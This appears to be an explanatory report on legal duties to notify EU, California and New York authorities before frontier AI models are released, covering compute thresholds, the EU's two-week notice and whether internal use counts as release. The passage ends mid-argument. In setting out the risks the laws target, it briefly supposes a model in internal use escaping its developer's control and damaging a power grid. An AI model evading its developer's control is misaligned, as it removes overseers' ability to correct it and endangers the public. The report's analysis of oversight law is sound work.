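# Legal duties to notify governments before a frontier AI model is released

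## The laws and the stages of a model's development

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A small number of companies develop them. Until a model is released, meaning that the general public can use it, outsiders learn mostly what its developer chooses to tell them. Laws in the European Union, California and New York limit that choice by requiring developers of the largest models to file certain information with public authorities. Some of these filings are due while a model is still in training or while only the developer's own staff can use it.

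The three laws attach their duties to different moments in a model's life, so the moments come first.

### From training plan to release

When planning a model, a developer's engineers decide how large it should be and how much data it should learn from, run smaller experiments, and reserve chips for the main training run. Because the developer has to allocate computing resources up front, it can know how much computation the model will take well before training ends. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, therefore expects developers to estimate this amount before the main run begins.

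That main run is pre-training. The model is a network of numerical parameters, or weights. Training software feeds it a very large body of text, code or images and adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the data. The model gains most of its general abilities this way. Later training shapes those abilities through fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

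Internal use can begin once the model is useful. The developer's staff can use it to write code or do research, including research on the next model. Partner access begins when the developer lets selected outside organisations use the unreleased model, for instance to test it for dangerous abilities or to build products on it. Release to the general public comes last, if it happens.

The stages can overlap. A company may use a half-finished model internally while training continues, give partners one version and the public another, or never release a model at all. It can also be hard to tell when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after the model reaches the market. On that reading, a coding version in April and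 a chat version in June are one model if both come from the same pre-training run in January. California and New York require developers to publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to count.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from them risks enforcement action.

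The statutes also use terms that don't exactly match "release". EU law refers to "placing on the market", the first time a developer makes a model available on the Union market. The state laws refer to "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. In the annex to its guidelines the European Commission describes two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the hardware:

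C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U the share of that peak they reach in practice. The second starts from the model, and for many large language models it comes down to a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

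Two of the annex's examples show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters took nearly twice as much, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The legal thresholds are far higher, at 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in both states. The Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days and the state threshold in about 234.

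The rules partly determine which compute a developer must count. For the EU threshold, the European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from, a technique known as distillation. The state definition is much shorter and covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

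Although the worry is about what a model can do, the Commission justifies counting operations on the grounds that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Compute has a second and probably bigger advantage for duties meant to apply before release. A developer can calculate it from the plan, before there is a model whose abilities can be tested.

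The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. A model that only transcribes speech can use a great deal of it, while distillation lets a developer pass on much of a large model's ability to a small one whose own compute count stays low. Thresholds also age, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's figure within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. The figure was still in the European Commission's text of *Article 51* as consolidated at 27 July 2026. A threshold that is too low may bring the authority more filings than it wants, but missing a capable model is worse for visibility before release, because the authority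 receives no filing for that model.

### The three laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers much more than frontier models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it did not change the August 2026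 start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The Act also applies to developers outside Europe if they place a model on the EU market.

California's law is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Developers send their confidential filings to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties against those that do not comply. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They made reporting mandatory because they found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

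Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the entire original text, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are often out of date. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version is closer to California's law but still differs markedly from it in some ways. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and has already opened registration. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

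### Which developers, and which risks

California's SB 53 and New York's *S. 8828* share their key definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun a training run and intends to use that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the state duties that matter before release fall only on large frontier developers. An independent start-up with $40 million in revenue could train one of the most advanced models in the field and not owe the state a summary of the risks from using it internally. If a company with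 $600 million in revenue controlled that start-up, the start-up would be a large frontier developer.

Catastrophic risk is the harm that both state laws are built around. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model's part in that incident has to be one of the following:

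- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it. For example, a foreseeable and material risk that a model in internal use would escape its developer's control and do $2 billion of damage to a power grid would qualify, even if no customer had ever used the model. Legislators excluded risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The harm must also come from a single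 incident, so thousands of small, unconnected frauds would probably not qualify, even if their combined damage were large.

The EU uses the concept of systemic risk, which is broader and much less exact. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because they do, or foreseeably could do, harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. The Commission's examples are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and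 threats to fundamental rights.

The EU definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in dollars. A model that could manipulate voters across several countries might well present a systemic risk, but it would not meet the state definition of catastrophic risk, because manipulation is not on the states' list. The EU standard for a high-impact capability also rises with the best models on record, which is one reason the Act also contains a fixed threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the strictest class, systemic-risk models, regardless of the developer's revenue. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore fall into that class but outside both state laws.

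### Five kinds of duty

The laws use different instruments, although people often speak of "reporting" or "notification" as if the laws all did the same thing. Which instrument applies makes a practical difference.

- Notice: the developer tells an authority about one particular event. A developer that learns its model will pass 10^25 FLOP has at most two weeks to notify the European Commission.
- Periodic report: the developer files on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. California's large frontier developers send OES summaries of their risk assessments of internal use, by default every three months.
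- Registration: the developer identifies itself to an authority and keeps its entry current. New York's large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts.
- Publication: the developer puts a document where anyone can read it. Frontier developers in both states must post a transparency report on their websites by the time they deploy a new model.
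- Approval: the developer has to wait for an authority's consent. Drug companies work under this rule, since they cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has authorised it.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. To register, it must file the statement and pay its share of the office's costs, but the office does not have to approve the model first. Both states also require notice of critical safety incidents, some of which could happen before release. Neither requires advance notice of a very large training run, as the EU does.

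| Duty on general-purpose or frontier models | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Incidents only | Incidents only |
| Periodic report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registration | No | No | Yes |
| Publication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | No | No | No |

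## The EU's two-week notice when training is expected to pass a compute threshold

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission of a very large model. This notice can be due before training starts, making it the earliest filing the three laws require about a particular model.

### The wording of Article 52(1)

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the core of the duty in one sentence. It applies to a model that "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. Developers cannot test a model before training it, so in practice the notice depends on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. In its guidelines, the Commission recognises only one other trigger, for companies that make very large changes to an existing high-impact model.

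In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission adds that it does not expect notices for models below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated them as systemic-risk models itself. The Commission would therefore not expect a notice from a developer that matched the world's best models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the developer's model would meet the definition of a systemic-risk model.

The duty falls on the "relevant provider", normally the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. Whether a model that never goes on sale in the EU needs a notice depends on what counts as placing on the market.

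Article 52 requires notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks", so two weeks is the outer limit. A developer that has its figures ready but waits twelve days to send the notice is arguably late already, although the article does not define how much delay is too much.

The two weeks start when the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The requirement is met when the running total of operations passes 10^25, which happens in the middle of training. Developers can know much earlier that it will be met, because they allocate their computing resources up front. The EU's legislators gave that reason in *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

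The European Commission ties the deadline to the compute estimate it expects developers to make before pre-training. If that estimate meets the threshold, the developer should send the notice within two weeks. As the law firm Orrick pointed out in *EU Commission* (2025), the draft guidelines said little about the notice, but the final version is explicit that it may be due before training ends.

Developers have some leeway over when they must notify. The Act refers to what is "known", while the Commission's guidelines refer to what a developer can "reasonably foresee" is "reasonably likely". A developer could argue before the Court of Justice that a likely outcome is not a known one. The difference hardly matters for a run that the company has already planned and paid for, but it could matter for later training that depends on early results. The Commission also doesn't specify how long before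 the run the developer must make its estimate. A company that finishes the estimate the day before training starts could send the notice as late as 13 days into the run.

Recital 112 also explains that early notice lets the AI Office anticipate which systemic-risk models are coming to the market and lets developers start talking to the office early. The legislators thought this especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because it may be harder to bring such a model into line with the law after release. The developer can't take back weights that other people have already downloaded.

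### What the notice contains

Under Article 52(1), the developer has to send the information necessary to show that the requirement has been met. For a model that passes the compute threshold, the European Commission asks for two things in particular:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the developer made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information

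The notice could fit on one page. Neither item covers the model's purpose, its possible capabilities, how the developer will secure the weights or when it plans to release the model. A developer can volunteer more, and the AI Office receives further documents later under other duties, but it mostly learns from the required notice that a very large model is coming and who is training it.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects the developer to document its assumptions. An estimate of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore represent anything from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. The margin makes little difference for a model far above the threshold, but the true figure for a model near the threshold could be on either side of it.

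### Two worked examples

Model X, a hypothetical model, has 400 billion active parameters and will learn from 50 trillion tokens. "Active" refers to a common design, the mixture of experts, in which the software uses only some of the model's parameters to process each token. The Commission gives the approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens for dense models, which use all their parameters every time. Its general method is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so for a mixture of experts the developer should count the active parameters only:

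6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If a developer estimates on 1 March that training a model will use twelve times the EU's compute threshold, and plans to start training on 1 April, the notice is due without delay and by 15 March at the latest, more than two weeks before training begins.

The words "it becomes known that it will be met" allow the two weeks to start before training passes the threshold. On 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the pre-training run would take about 56 days and would pass 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day. If the two weeks started only then, notice would be due around day 19, with a third of the training already done. The earlier trigger makes the deadline about five weeks earlier.

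The second model is smaller, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

A model whose training compute is estimated at 90% of the threshold needs no notice. With a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the threshold, but the European Commission bases the duty on the estimate. It asks developers whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor their actual and expected compute closely during training and for the rest of the model's life.

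If later training, such as reinforcement learning, adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25, and the model crosses the 10^25 threshold a third of the way through the added training. The earlier 9 × 10^24 FLOP still counts because both stages are part of the same model's lifecycle. The deadline for the notice depends on when the developer knew about the extra training.

| When the developer plans the extra training | What starts the two weeks | Is the notice due before release? |
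|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The first estimate, which should already have come to 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| After pre-training, before release | The decision to do the extra training | Usually, but a fast developer could release first |
| After release, for an improved version | The decision to do the extra training | No, the public already has the original version |
| Never as a whole, only in small rounds | The point at which it can foresee the total passing 10^25, or at the latest the crossing itself | It depends on the pace |

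In the second row, the extra 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training would take about seven days on 10,000 H100s. A developer could decide on the extra training, finish it and release the model within two weeks. In that case, only the words "without delay" would require it to notify the Commission before release.

If another company did the extra training, it would not normally count as the model's provider. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's compute, and here it takes exactly a third. Combining models can also put a developer over the threshold. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each need no notice separately, but a developer that merges their weights into one model has to count the compute of both, a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

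### Contesting the classification

A developer may dispute that its model belongs in the strictest class. Under Article 52(2), it can send arguments with its notice to show that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

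The most natural argument is that the model will not match the best models despite its compute. This might work for the smaller model above, because 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is barely over the threshold and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. The Commission also compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so a model that would have been among the leaders in 2024 may no longer count as one. The argument would be much harder to make for Model X, which is at twelve times the threshold.

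A developer could also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. It cannot base this argument on planned safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests about biological weapons or blocking suspicious users. The Commission considers that such a model still presents systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and mitigating. The safeguards can help the developer meet that duty but can't exempt it. This rule makes sense because the notice may arrive before training starts, when the safeguards have only been planned. Without it, any developer with a convincing safety plan could avoid the obligations that require it to carry out the plan.

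Developers who contest the classification must disclose much more than those who accept it. The Commission asks for information about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. Developers can forecast these results with scaling analysis, in which they train a series of smaller models, measure how scores rise with size and compute, and extend the trend to the planned model. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how they select and process the data, their training techniques, and the tools they expect the model to use.

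A developer that accepts its model's classification can send only a compute estimate and the method behind it, but one that contests the classification has to say how capable it expects the model to be. The most detailed notices will therefore tend to cover models that their developers believe are behind the leading ones. Notices for the models most likely to set a new record need not include any forecast of what those models will be able to do.

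A developer that contests the classification must still meet every obligation for systemic-risk models from the moment the model meets the condition, including while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the developer a draft of the decision and hear its reply. A rejection under Article 52(3) confirms the classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end only when it informs the developer. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the developer may not get an answer before its planned release.

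The Commission can also revisit an acceptance. The developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. According to the FAQ, the Commission may also consider information that arrives after the notice and set conditions for a later reassessment. A forecast made before training may well be wrong, and the developer will have real test results a few months later.

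### Designating a model without a notice

If a developer fails to send a notice, the European Commission can itself designate the model once it learns of the model. It then treats the obligations as having applied since the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not postpone them. The developer may also face a fine.

The Commission can also designate a model that never met the compute threshold. Under Article 52(4) it may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcement. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include test results, the number of users and the tools the model can use. In this case the obligations begin when the Commission informs the developer. Under Article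 52(5) the developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal, if it gives new, objective and detailed reasons.

Designation can fill a gap in the compute rule, but it is less useful for early warning. The Commission must first know that the model exists, and several of the criteria, such as the number of users, are hard to apply before release. For a model still in training, the Commission would probably depend on an insider or on its own questions to the company. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. By then, according to Mätzler, the office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk.

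### Is compute a good trigger?

The argument for a compute threshold is that developers know early how much compute they will use, can measure it, and usually get a more capable model by using more. A threshold can therefore identify the models most likely to be dangerous before they are trained. Each part of this argument is true only within limits.

Developers tend to know early how much compute pre-training will use, because large runs are expensive and companies prepare for them carefully. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who called smaller experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run.

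The compute used in heavy post-training is less predictable. A developer might budget 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, see the model's scores still rising, and triple the budget a week later. The smaller model in the example could cross the threshold this way after pre-training, when the developer may be close to releasing it or have already done so. A developer that tracks its compute would still know to notify the Commission, but the Commission would lose most of the warning time.

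The developer can also measure training compute fairly easily, because it knows its chips, running times and model. The European Commission counts all operations equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic. The Commission leaves out some compute that helps make a model more capable, such as the training of reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.

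Outsiders can check much less. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from public information and, where developers disclose too little, from benchmark scores. When it tested the score-based method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Without the developer's records, the Commission would have trouble proving that a company near the threshold owed it a notice.

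The link between compute and capability is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. There are many exceptions. *Transformer* reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

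That case is a weak objection to the notice, because the threshold only has to separate models that need a notice from models that don't, not rank the models above it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the EU threshold. The cases that matter for early warning are very capable models that fall below the threshold.

Efficiency gains can make a model more capable without more training compute. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute used to train GPT-4, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP, however, because it assumes the model took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. The company improved its model without clearly using more compute, and outsiders can't tell whether the training passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

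Distillation can widen the gap much further. Suppose Model X generates one trillion tokens of private training data for a student model with 30 billion parameters, which is trained on ten trillion tokens in total. Training the student takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the data adds about 8 × 10^23, at two operations per active parameter per token, and the developer has to count this because the data is not public. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, roughly a quarter of the threshold. The 1.2 × 10^26 that went into Model X does not count toward the student, even though the student may have learned much of what Model X can do.

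If the developer of the larger model, Model X, was subject to the Act, the Commission would have had a notice for it, so distillation mainly lets abilities the Commission already knows about spread undetected. Distillation is a more serious problem when the larger model was outside the Act's reach, because the Commission may then have had no notice for either model.

Some abilities come from computation a model does while answering, not from training compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do more of this computation, and a developer can improve their results by letting them work for longer. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its score-based estimates because the relationship between training compute and scores may be different for them. The EU total doesn't include the computation used to answer users' questions after training.

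A test of capabilities would be a more direct measure of what the law aims to regulate, but it needs a trained model. The Act's combination is therefore sensible for a notice. Compute brings a model in early, evidence about its capabilities can take it out again, and designation can add models the threshold missed. The exact figure is difficult to set because it also triggers the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which are far more demanding than sending a one-page notice for a fairly ordinary model. A lower threshold for the notice alone would catch more of the capable small models without putting all of them in the strictest class.

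The European Commission explains in a Q&A that it may adjust the threshold or add others by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so that the class continues to cover only the most advanced models. It has also published six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

### How many models, and whether there is a public list

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it thinks probably took less but might have reached that threshold. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The newest models counted are from mid-2025, so the total by December 2026 is almost certainly higher. No precise current figure is public.

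*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios. It assumed that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, if a threshold were set at the size of the largest run, the largest run would be ten times the threshold about a year and a half later.

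None of these figures measures how many notices were sent. Epoch AI counts models worldwide, including some that may never reach the EU market. It also lists OpenAI's o1 separately, although o1 probably builds on an earlier large model, in which case the Commission would treat the two as one. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the extra time for models on the market before 2 August 2025 can also cover a version released today if it comes from an old pre-training run. Such a version could reach the public under a new name without any notice. For models still in training on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notices within two weeks of that date.

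The 2026 AI Omnibus does not appear to have changed any of this. The European Commission marks amendments in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and there are none in Article 52. The 10^25 figure in Article 51 also remains. The Commission mentions no change to the obligations in Articles 53 to 55 in its July 2026 account of the Omnibus.

Article 52(6), also unchanged, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, but sets no date for the first edition. The Commission does not seem to have published a list. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its FAQ doesn't mention one. When it announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it published the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but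 no list of models. Citing the German news outlet heise, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

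## Whether internal use or access for selected partners counts as release

Companies that place their models on the EU market must give the threshold notice. A company that trains an equally large model and keeps it in-house may not have to notify the Commission, and its staff could use the model for a long time before anyone outside knows about it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The California and New York rules depend on whether a company "deploys" a model, which means something different from placing it on the EU market.

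### The two legal terms

A company can meet either legal definition without releasing the model to the general public.

Article 3(9) of the EU AI Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Supplying a single business customer in the EU is enough, but a model that nobody in the EU can get is not on the Union market, however widely it is used elsewhere. Only the first supply counts, so a company places each model on the market once. The European Commission treats all of a developer's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a new version doesn't normally count as a new placing.

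The Commission's examples include offering a model through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it), uploading it for download, copying it onto a customer's own servers, and building it into a chatbot or a phone app. Its last example is certain kinds of internal use.

Under the state laws, giving any third party access to a model counts as release unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The third party doesn't have to be a paying customer or a member of the public.

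A developer that privately licenses a model to a single bank has deployed it, even though the public can't use it. The developer has also placed the model on the EU market if the bank is in Frankfurt, but not if the bank is in Chicago.

### Four cases

| Who can use the model | Release to the public? | Placing on the EU market? | Deploying under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff | No | Depends on the use, and disputed | No |
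| An outside evaluator | No | Probably not | No |
| Selected companies outside the EU | No | Only if the model reaches the EU through them | Yes, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| Buyers of a product sold in the EU that contains the model | Yes, if the public can use the model through it | Yes | Yes, if buyers can use the model through it |

A developer has not deployed a model under California or New York law if only its own staff use it, whatever they do with it, because no third party has the model. Both states cover internal use through a separate duty, the internal-use summary. In the EU, the answer depends on how the model is used. The European Commission regards a model as placed on the market if the developer's internal use is essential to a product or service that outsiders receive, or affects people's rights in the EU. For example, an American developer's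 personnel department might use an unreleased model to rank applicants for jobs in its Paris office. The ranking plausibly affects the applicants' rights, so on the Commission's view the developer has probably placed the model on the EU market, even though nobody outside the company can use it.

The exception in the state laws covers lending a model to an outside evaluator, as long as evaluation is the primary purpose. A testing firm that also used the model for its own accounting would start to look like an ordinary customer. The EU definition has no such exception, but this matters only for evaluators inside the EU, since one in London, for example, is outside the Union market. Lending the model for free would not settle the matter, because free supply can still be commercial. The developer would probably rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model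 is on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as the law firm CMS notes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. A sealed laboratory test in Berlin is therefore more likely to be exempt than a trial on a Berlin hospital's live network.

Giving the model to selected companies outside the EU normally counts as deploying it under the state laws, because those companies are third parties. It does not by itself put the model on the Union market. But if one of the companies builds the model into its own software and sells that software in the EU, the European Commission then considers the model to be on the Union market. The original developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the other company becomes the provider.

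For example, a Californian developer might license an unreleased model to a software company in Texas, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. If the contract does not exclude the EU market, the Californian developer has the EU duties, possibly before it knows about the Spanish customers. If the contract does exclude it, the Texan company has the duties, although it may not know how much compute was used to train the model. A careful developer will write the exclusion into every partner contract, and the Commission may then have to get its information from a company that did not train the model.

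A developer that builds its own model into a product and sells the product in the EU has placed the model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, covers this directly. The buyers don't need to know which model the product uses. Under the state laws, whether the model has been released depends more on what the buyers can do with it. Someone who types questions into a chatbot is using the model, but someone who buys an email service that uses the model to filter spam can't give it instructions, so it is less clear that the developer has made the model available to them.

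### The argument that the EU Act does not cover internal use

The hardest of these cases in EU law is a model that only the developer's staff use, especially if they use it for research on the next model. The argument that the AI Act does not cover such a model depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the market. An AI system is a model together with the interface and other components that make it usable. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The legislators therefore had a term that covered in-house use and applied it only to systems. This is a strong textual argument that in-house use alone does not bring a model's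 provider under the Act, because that reading gives the difference in wording a purpose.

Another premise comes from Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models but excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this premise, a model that helps researchers design its successor isn't yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, so it can't be a systemic-risk model either. But recital 97 describes the exclusion as applying only to models used solely for those purposes. If the company's lawyers also use the model to draft contracts, the exclusion becomes much harder to claim.

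Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity "regarding" a model before the model is on the market or in service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on the model, such as planning and testing it, but not work that staff do with it once it is useful. If he is right, the exemption covers engineers who are fine-tuning a model but not colleagues who use the finished model to write software. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers every stage from planning to post-training or only some of them.

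The most direct support comes from another sentence in recital 97, which says the obligations for models should "in any case not apply" when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. That describes a good deal of in-house research. This support is limited because the Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles but does not let them override the articles. However, this recital agrees with the most natural reading of Article 2(1)(a), so it doesn't need to override it.

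### The argument that it does

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research treats whether Article 2(1) covers internal use as an open question and sets out four readings under which it would.

- Under point (a), a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. An American company that gives its engineers in Dublin an in-house coding agent would be doing this.
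- Point (a) also covers placing a system on the market, which might include using it in one's own business. The EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity.
- Point (b) covers "deployers" located in the EU. In the EU Act a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which has nothing to do with "deploy" in the state laws. A developer with European staff could be the deployer of its own system.
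- Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use a system's output in the Union. A company could run a research agent in California and send the results to its researchers in Munich.

The reading based on the deforestation law is the weakest. Pistillo concedes that it may not fit the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and that it would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". The reading based on output is the broadest, because it can apply even if the model never leaves the United States. The reading based on own use fits the text best, since Article 3(11) expressly mentions own use.

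All four readings are about AI systems, but the threshold notice and the duties to manage systemic risk are about models. Pistillo therefore needs a way to get from the system to the model, and he finds it in recital 97. Where a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. His argument then runs as follows:

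1. To be useful in-house, a model usually has to be part of a system with tools, permissions and an interface.
2. A developer that gives this system to its staff in the EU puts it into service.
3. Recital 97 therefore treats the model inside it as placed on the market.
4. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) no longer help the developer, because both depend on the model not yet being on the market.

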